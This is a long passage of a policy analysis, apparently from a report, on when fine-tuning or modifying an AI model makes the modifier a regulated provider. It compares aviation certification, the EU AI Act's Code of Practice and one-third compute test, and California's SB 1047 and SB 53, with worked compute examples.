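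The holder of the type certificate can apply to amend it. Anyone else who wants to make a major change must apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves the change and its effects on the original design. The original certificate still covers the rest. Israel Aerospace Industries has used supplemental certificates to turn Boeing 767 passenger jets into freighters, although the work includes cutting a large cargo door into the fuselage. An applicant needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

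This is a useful way to define a new product because it depends on how much of the old assessment remains valid. An AI regulator could use the same definition. The original developer's approval would still cover its language model, and the firm that fine-tuned the model on contracts would hold a supplemental certificate for the fine-tuning.

The firm would need to learn from the developer exactly which version it started from, which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for, how the developer ran those tests and what the results were. It would also need to know enough about the safety training to check whether fine-tuning had weakened it. If the developer later discovered a defect, someone would have to tell the firm.

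European aviation rules require an applicant for a supplemental certificate to show that it has adequate information, either from its own resources or through an arrangement with the type certificate holder. If the applicant relies on an arrangement, the holder must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to cooperate on keeping the modified aircraft safe.

The AI Act has a weaker counterpart for high-risk systems. When a third party becomes the new provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. CERRE notes that the extent of this help is unsettled, and that the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

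Side-by-side tests of the original and modified versions can make up for some missing information, but they cannot recover the training data or the developer's unpublished test results. A customer that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service has even less information.

Fine-tuning also has less predictable side effects than installing a cargo door. Aircraft engineers can trace the new loads through the fuselage and leave unaffected systems alone. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and training a model on contracts might make it more willing to answer questions about weapons. An adapter's effects on behaviour are no easier to contain. A certificate for the fine-tuning alone would therefore require tests of the whole modified model. Anyone combining two separately certified adapters would also need to test the combination, just as an aircraft installer must check that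 a new modification is compatible with earlier ones.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the closest equivalent to relying on an old approval. Independent experts prepared the Code, and developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

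Before releasing such a model, a signatory assesses its systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use
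- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

If a signatory deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

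The Code reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The signatory compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with the AI Office having received its report. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safety measures. The Code assumes this if the signatory developed the model itself or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable. The first condition allows a signatory to use an older model as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code.

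The signatory must then show three things about the new model:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from measurement error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including in their safety measures, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

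The third condition matters most for fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals might leave its scores on a biology benchmark unchanged, so the model could meet the second condition and still be much more dangerous. The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and missing information.

A model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent experts, and the signatory does not have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. The signatory must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

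### When small changes add up

Suppose the maker of the intensive care software compares each update only with the version before it, and an update passes if it loses no more than two percentage points of sensitivity. After five updates, the model's detection rate could fall from 90 per cent of emergencies to 80 per cent, even though every update passed. If the maker also compares each version with the original, as the FDA recommends, the total loss cannot exceed two points.

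US law has a similar safeguard when a maker seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan. The maker must use the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after it has been cleared separately.

The AI Act has no such explicit rule for a series of unplanned changes. A provider could make a dozen updates, each too small to affect compliance noticeably. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra cost. Comparing every update with the originally assessed version might be cheaper, as long as the provider keeps that version and the old tests still reflect how people use the system.

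A rule on accumulated changes may not be enough, as aviation shows. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant enough to require meeting newer safety standards, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. Yet it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. After two crashes that killed 346 people, an international panel convened by the FAA recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft. The crashes had several causes, including flawed assessments of new flight-control software, so requiring a new type certificate might not have prevented them.

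Under the European Commission's Code, risk could build up over a series of small changes. A developer might show that model B is similarly safe to model A, complete B's assessment and then use B as the reference for model C. The Code does not expressly require a comparison between C and A. It allows small gains in capability at each step, and several together might materially increase the risk even if no single gain does. The Code also bars developers from relying on a reference when there are other reasonable grounds for concern. This may prevent the build-up, but only if the developer or the AI Office considers earlier models as well as the latest reference.

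### Changes by people outside the plan

A predetermined change plan works because the maker controls the updates and answers to the regulator for following the protocol. A hospital that gets the intensive care model and retrains it on its own has not agreed to the maker's protocol and may never have seen it.

A developer that hosts the fine-tuning itself could write a plan for its customers' changes. It could limit the training data, test every modified model and refuse to run those that fail. Once people can download the weights, the developer can publish the same plan but has no technical means of enforcing it.

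The developer can still test in advance what others might do to its model. The Code requires safety measures robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they may have to withstand. A developer could fine-tune its own model to remove the refusals and assess the result before release. This would help it judge the risk of releasing the original, but would not count as assessing every model that others later make from it.

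A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model could sign the Code and use the original model as its safe reference. It would then need to know enough about the original to compare the two models, and the weights alone do not provide all the information needed for a full assessment. The Model Report would help, but the original developer sends it to the AI Office and has no general duty to share it with modifiers.

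## How does the European Commission's one-third compute test work?

Under the AI Act, general-purpose models can be "modified or fine-tuned into new models" (Recital 97), but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule in section 3.2 and explain the arithmetic in an annex.

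### The legal test and its indicator

The Commission considers a downstream modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It cites the Blue Guide for the idea that only important changes create a new product. Unlike the Blue Guide, the Commission does not always require a new hazard or a higher risk. A modification that greatly widens the range of tasks a model can perform is enough, even if the model becomes no more dangerous.

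A modifier would find it hard to judge such a change in advance, so the Commission adds an indicator that is easier to check. The modifier counts as a provider if it trains the modification with more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

It is unclear what happens when the legal test and the one-third indicator give different results. The Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions to its 10^23 FLOP indicator for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but Section 3.2 contains no such statement about the one-third figure. The guidelines generally call for a case-by-case assessment, which suggests someone could become a provider through a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect. However, the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use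 more than a third of the original compute.

A firm might strip the safety training from a systemic-risk model using a thousandth of the original compute. This may well change the systemic risk significantly, so the firm could be a provider under the legal test even though it used far less than the one-third of compute that indicates provider status. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the significant change itself as the trigger, which is the better reading of the guidelines. A firm that relied on the FAQ would still have a good argument against a fine.

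Two further conditions follow from the Act's definitions. The modifier must place the modified model on the EU market, which can include using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The modified model must still be general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg point out that a firm can avoid the duties by modifying a model until it can do only a narrow task, such as correcting the syntax of one programming language.

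### A worked example

The developer's model from the earlier example has 70 billion weights and took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. One third of that compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The software firm now fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion tokens of contracts, ten times as many as before. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

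The number of weights appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. A modifier that trains the whole of an existing model therefore meets the one-third criterion if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Very few firms have trillions of tokens of their own, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

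Training an adapter on the same contracts would reduce the compute by only about a third, to roughly 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. An adapter may have less than 1 per cent as many weights as the model, but every training token still has to pass through the frozen weights, and the corrections have to pass back through them. The firm skips only the step of calculating changes to the frozen weights.

### If the modifier does not know the original figure

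Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and the AI Act does not clearly entitle modifiers to the figure. The European Commission's FAQ lists computing resources as part of the documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities, but not as part of the documentation it gives to firms that build on the model.

A modifier that cannot be expected to know the figure must first try to estimate it. The annex offers two methods. One is the formula of six operations per weight per token. The other uses the hardware:

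training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

In one of the Commission's examples, a language model's documentation lists 370,000 hours on chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved half their peak speed, the training compute was about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a modifier's threshold would be one-third of that, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

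If the modifier cannot make an estimate, it uses a fallback threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The thresholds for a model with 70 billion weights would be as follows.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold | Training tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
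| The original used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| The figure is unknown and the model is not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |
| The figure is unknown and the model is a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 trillion |

If the developer in the example publishes neither its token count nor any information about its hardware, the software firm's threshold falls by a factor of 63, from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens would still use only 1/79 of the lower threshold. But a firm that continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of medical papers would become a provider, only because the developer withheld this information.

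The fallbacks also create an odd jump between models trained with similar amounts of compute. If two developers don't disclose their training compute, and one used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.1 × 10^25, the actual thirds are 3.0 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24. But the fallback is 3.3 × 10^22 for the smaller model and 100 times higher for the larger one. Someone modifying the smaller, less capable model would become a provider after using much less compute, although with much lighter duties.

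Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the original model's training compute before they start. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes how providers and licensees can address these responsibilities in their contracts, and a licensee could ask for the figure there. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no chance to negotiate this.

### Which compute counts

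The annex gives training compute two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model that has systemic risk or is being checked for it, it means cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Cumulative compute includes:

- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including any data that the developer then discards
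- training any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point.

The test does not count compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), or failed experiments. It also excludes compute used to train separate reward models, which score answers, and teacher models used for distillation.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can decide whether a modifier passes the threshold. Suppose a firm has a model write 100 answers to each of many problems and trains on the best ten. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on one takes about six. If the answers are equally long, the firm uses 200 units of compute on writing for every 60 on training. If the training alone amounted to 10 per cent of the original compute, the training and writing together would amount to 43 per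 cent.

For a systemic-risk model, the firm would clearly have to count the compute used to write the answers. For an ordinary model, it could argue that writing answers does not directly update any weights, especially in the case of the 90 answers it threw away. The guidelines do not address this question for reinforcement learning, where generating answers can take much of the compute.

The annex also accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure. This is reasonable for a developer planning a large run, but two such errors can combine. If a modifier underestimates its own compute by the full margin and overestimates the original's by the same margin, a modification reported as 20 per cent of the original's compute could actually be 37 per cent. The problem is smaller if the modifier uses the same formula for both figures, because an error in the number of weights cancels out.

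### Why the threshold is relative

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because it wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. Training on 1 billion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 70 billion weights as for one with 7 billion. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, someone modifying the larger model would reach it with a tenth of the data needed for the smaller one.

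It does so only for the number of weights. Two models might each have 70 billion weights, with one trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Someone modifying the first would become a provider after training it on 1 trillion more tokens, and someone modifying the second after 5 trillion more. The Commission does not explain why the same additional training should matter less when the original developer used more data, although extra training arguably changes a thoroughly trained model less.

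The Commission gives other reasons for attaching new duties to modifications above the threshold. It expects the model's properties to have changed enough that regulators and downstream firms need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright and training-summary duties relevant. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission expects that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would affect systemic risk. The guidelines cite no experiments to support a threshold of one third rather than, say, a tenth.

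### How the test changed between April and July 2025

In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed fixed thresholds, rather than the relative one the Commission later adopted. At that stage, the AI Office planned to presume that a model was general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. A modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties after using a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. For a systemic-risk model, a modifier would have taken on the additional duties after using a third of 10^25 FLOP.

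Under the draft, the software firm would have become a provider after training on about 8 billion tokens. Under the final guidelines, it can train on 5 trillion, or 630 times as many, before becoming one. For any model above the final 10^23 threshold, one-third of the model's training compute is at least ten times the draft's threshold for ordinary duties.

The change also greatly raises the threshold for the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the draft's threshold for the systemic-risk duties was about 3 per cent of the original compute. The final threshold is one third, or 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on such a model and stay below the threshold, even though that is three times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch.

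The fixed thresholds survive in the fallbacks, with the lower one raised tenfold to match the new definition of a general-purpose model. Several other parts of the draft changed too:

- The draft presumed that a modifier above the threshold was a provider, whereas the final guidelines call the threshold "indicative".
- The draft treated large modifications by the original provider as potentially creating distinct models. The final guidelines do not.
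- The draft had a separate rule for modifications that take an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP, and the final guidelines omit it.
- The draft presumed that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent, compared with the final 30 per cent error margin.

In the draft, the AI Office also assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines omit this assumption and make only the much safer claim that few modifications may currently meet the compute criterion.

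### What the new provider has to do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission limits the modifier's duties to the modification, following Recital 109. If the software firm trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of legal and business text, it would have to document that training and give the relevant information to firms that build on the modified model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content would cover only the 6 trillion tokens it added. A firm outside the EU would also need to appoint a representative there. Some of these duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence.

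The developer would remain the provider of the original model, and anyone wanting the modified model's full history would have to read both firms' documents. This division works well for training data, since each firm can describe what it used, but less well for behaviour, because a description of the modification alone may not show how the new training interacts with the old.

If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. The modifier then takes on all the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

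These include notifying the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks can begin before training does, because a firm that has budgeted for such a large run will usually know that it will cross the threshold. The notification must include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the firm estimated it.

The modifier can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safety measures have removed the systemic risk. The Commission treats safety measures as a way to manage the risk, not as a reason to reclassify the model. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

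The draft stated that the modifier of a systemic-risk model would have to assess the risks anew, and that its duties would not be limited to the modification. The final guidelines state only that the modifier must comply with the duties for systemic-risk models. The effect is probably the same in practice, because a firm can hardly test whether its fine-tuning has made a model better at planning cyberattacks without testing the whole model.

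### Changes by the original provider

The one-third test never applies to the original provider. Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, everything the provider does to its model, or has others do, after starting the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that this work never creates a new model, whether before or after release.

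If the developer spent another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, doubling the total, the law would still treat the result as the same model. But the software firm would become a provider if it did the same to downloaded weights, because it would have used three times the threshold.

The European Commission explains this choice in its general FAQ on the AI Act. Developers constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and they also carry out larger rounds of training and sell the results under new names. The Commission found it hard to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. To provide legal certainty, it therefore treats all versions a provider makes from the same pre-training run as one model for now. As a result, a release that the developer advertises as a new model may not count as one under the Act. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because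 that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

The provider still has duties when it changes its model. It must keep the documentation up to date, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the risks continuously. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP must track its compute throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past that level. The Commission has therefore replaced the question of whether a provider's model is new with a continuing duty to keep its assessment current, which seems sensible for a provider that remains in control of its model.

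Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) noted that the guidelines only partly settled whether a later modification could end that extra time. The Commission's FAQ has since accepted that the transition period may still apply to a current release. Oddly, a provider could therefore release a much-improved version under a new name in late 2026 and still have months before its duties apply, as long as the version came from the same pre-training run as a model on the market before August 2025.

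The lifecycle rule also depends on recognising a large pre-training run. If a provider trained its existing weights on another 10 trillion tokens of general text, it could call this further development of the old model, while a regulator could call it a second pre-training run. The guidelines give no figure that would settle the disagreement.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A customer can often fine-tune a closed model through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a modified copy, keeps it, and gives the customer permission to use it.

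Who modified the model is unclear here, because the customer chose the data and wanted the change, but the developer carried out the training. The European Commission says in a footnote that this needs a case-by-case assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned copy is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third test does not apply. The developer remains responsible for the copy, including any systemic risk it poses. If the customer counts as the modifier, the one-third test applies, and the customer may have to use a fallback threshold because it does not know the original model's training compute.

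Control is worth considering because a developer that holds the weights can check the customer's data and switch off a dangerous copy. It can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights.

But control of the weights may not decide every case. According to the Commission's general FAQ, it also matters under whose authority the training took place, and contracts can help to establish this. A provider can be a firm that has a model developed for it. So a bank that commissions a very large fine-tuning run, owns the result under its contract and markets it under its own brand could be the provider, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

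### Three modifiers at 30 per cent

Suppose firm A downloads the developer's model, trains it further using 30 per cent of the original compute, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the result. Firm B does the same to firm A's version, and firm C does the same to firm B's. The three firms have no other connection.

None of them passes the one-third threshold, but Firm C's model has received additional training equal to 90 per cent of the developer's original training. The guidelines compare each modification with the original model and do not add up the work of unconnected modifiers. No firm in the chain would have to document its changes, and the developer's documentation would describe only the original model.

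Under the legal test, the Commission could still treat firm C as a provider at 30 per cent if firm C's own training significantly changed the model's capabilities. It would be harder to hold firm C responsible for changes that built up gradually, since the legal test also refers to what "the modification" brought about.

Nor is it clear what "the original model" means for firms B and C. It could mean the developer's model, or it could mean the version that each firm downloaded. The choice makes no difference if every firm spends the same amount, because the later firms' shares only fall when measured against a model that has already had more training. It does matter if each firm spends 30 per cent of all the compute that has gone into the version it received:

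| Firm | Share of the compute in the version it received | Share of the compute in the developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 39% |
| C | 30% | 51% |

Firms B and C are providers if the baseline is the developer's model, but no firm is if the baseline is the version each one received. One argument for using the developer's model is that it is still the only model in the chain with a provider, because firm A never became the provider of a new one. But the Commission's indicator is meant to show how much a modifier has changed a model, and firm B changed firm A's version. Firm B may also be unable to find out how much compute firm A used.

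If a company tried to use this gap by dividing its training among three contractors, a regulator could still attribute all the training to that company, because the Act's definition of a provider covers anyone who has a model developed. The guidelines are less explicit about whether to add together three 30 per cent modifications that a company makes itself, a year apart. Adding them is the sensible reading, since the company could otherwise avoid the threshold by pausing between modifications.

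### A small modification that crosses 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A modifier then adds 2 per cent, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above that level.

If the developer had done this training itself, the result would clearly still be the same model, and the developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

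When someone other than the original developer makes the modification, the modified model still seems to qualify as a systemic-risk model. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has the capabilities of one, and under the annex that total includes the training of weights that a developer used as a starting point. But systemic-risk duties fall on a provider, and a 2 per cent modification is far too small to make the modifier one under the indicator. The original developer has no systemic-risk duties either, because its own model is still below 10^25 FLOP.

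Under the AI Office's April draft, anyone who modified a model without systemic-risk status became the provider of a systemic-risk model as soon as the total compute passed 10^25, if they knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, because the original developer had never needed to. The final guidelines omit this rule without explanation. Their section on systemic-risk models covers only modifications of models that already had that status.

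The rule was arguably unnecessary, because a model's move from ordinary to systemic-risk status could itself count as a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider under the legal test anyway. But 2 per cent more training is unlikely to change what a model can do, and the Commission has repeatedly said that it wants few modifiers to become providers. The omission makes the Commission unlikely to pursue such a small modification, but the presumption in Article 51(2) remains binding law, and the guidelines cannot remove it.

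The Commission could avoid the most absurd results by accepting that the numbers are too imprecise to matter. The original developer's estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 may be wrong by up to 30 per cent, so its model could already have been well above 10^25. The gap is more serious when a modification adds 30 per cent more compute, which could take a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 without making the modifier a provider under the indicator.

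Merging models can push the cumulative total over the threshold with almost no new compute. If someone averages the weights of two models that each took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the annex counts the training of both, so the total would be 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Most merged models share an ancestor, though, and the annex does not specify whether to count the shared pre-training once or twice.

### Legal status and enforcement

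The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Court could decide that a modifier becomes a provider well below the one-third threshold, or that the Act imposes no provider duties on modifiers of general-purpose models at all. Hacker and Holweg want a test that combines a compute threshold with a check for new or greater risks.

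The Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology and the market develop, but it does not appear to have revised the test so far. Its general FAQ repeated the one-third figure and both fallbacks in April 2026, and its publication page still carried the 18 July 2025 version of the guidelines in May. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the rules in the 2025 version, so the dates are probably mistakes.

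The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models. No public decision appears to have applied the one-third test to a modifier yet.

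## Where do American and Chinese rules draw the line?

American laws and bills mostly rely on a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. They are less clear about what happens when one firm performs almost all of those operations and another adds a few more. China has no compute threshold and regulates the services that people build on models.

One example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A software firm with $20 million in annual revenue downloads the model, fine-tunes all its weights on 1 billion tokens of contracts and sells access to the modified model. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the original training compute. If a cloud chip costs $2 an hour and performs 500 trillion operations per second, the firm pays about $6,700 for the fine-tuning.

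According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models so far have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### SB 1047: the original developer answers for most copies

California's SB 1047 contained the most detailed American rule on derivatives, but it never took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It divided responsibility for copies as follows:

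- The original developer had duties for "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations.
- Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

The software firm would have needed 5,000 times as much fine-tuning to count as a developer. At the prices above, that would have cost about $33 million.

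Before it began training, the original developer needed a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. An early version of the bill went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning.

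Read literally, the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would buy about 9 × 10^24 operations in this example. The developer would then have been responsible for an unmodified copy and for one that someone had spent $12 million fine-tuning, but perhaps not for the software firm's $6,700 version. Legislators can hardly have intended this. The law firm Pillsbury summarised the bill as if the cost condition did not apply to derivatives, and thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, described 3 × 10^25 operations as the point at which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative.

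Opponents mainly objected that the bill made developers responsible for strangers' work. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the bill would damage open-source AI. Other opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

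Some of these fears went beyond what the bill's final text required. Developers had to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, and they had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. According to Thezvi's guide, the attorney general could seek fines only if a failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled critical harm, and otherwise could seek only a court order. Supporters of the bill wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still release a covered model openly after testing it.

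Placing duties on the developer also made sense, because only the developer can test the model before its weights become public and decide whether to publish them. But the threshold for shifting responsibility was very high. An outside party could have spent tens of millions of dollars training the model on new data, and the original developer would still have had to plan for the result, though it is hard to see how any developer could test for that.

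The fixed threshold was also proportionally lower for larger models. For the model in this example, 3 × 10^25 operations is a quarter of the original training compute, fairly close to the European Commission's one-third. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would be only 3 per cent.

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to derivatives, because someone can remove a model's safety training for far less than $10 million.

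### SB 53: whose compute counts?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits SB 1047's pre-training safety procedures, annual audits and shutdown requirement. SB 53 also has no category for derivatives, so the software firm's position depends on two of the law's definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

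A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold.

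The contract model appears to be a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the software firm itself has used only 6 × 10^21 operations, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

The better reading is that the firm doesn't have to count the developer's compute. A regulator could argue that it does, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the threshold for a frontier model, which counts the original training run. But then a student who trained an adapter over a weekend would also have to count the developer's compute. That reading would make the words about what the person "has used" almost redundant. It would also conflict with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

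Published summaries address whether a modified model qualifies, but they do not settle whether the person who modified it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that, under identical wording in New York, later training could push a model over the threshold.

The better reading leaves a gap much like the one at 10^25 FLOP in the EU. If a firm unconnected to the original developer fine-tunes a model from just below 10^26 operations to just above, the result is a frontier model, but no one counts as its frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report about it.

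### What the revenue threshold changes

Even if a court adopted the stricter reading, SB 53 would impose few duties on the software firm. The firm would have to publish a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and comply with whistleblower protections.

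The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so the software firm could break the reporting rules without incurring them. An employee could still sue the firm for retaliation.

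In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed setting the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee's later analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opposition.

High revenue does not by itself make a company a frontier developer. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could fine-tune the same open-weight model and, on the better reading, have no obligations. A large AI company that had already trained its own frontier model would be a frontier developer because of that earlier model. The reporting duty covers a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", without specifying that the company must have trained the original. The AI company might therefore have to file a report for fine-tuning a competitor's model when the bank would not, even if they used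 identical data.

### "Substantially modified", as the developer defines it

SB 53 requires a new report when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but it does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a report.

A large developer in effect writes its own definition. It could base this on a compute threshold, a rise in scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, or something else. The definition has legal force because the state can penalise a large developer for not following its framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it has no definition, either from the statute or of its own.

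Unlike the European Commission's one-third test, this trigger mostly concerns the original developer's own updates.

California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the state's definitions need updating. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. Stating in the definitions whether inherited compute counts would help with both.

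### New York and Illinois

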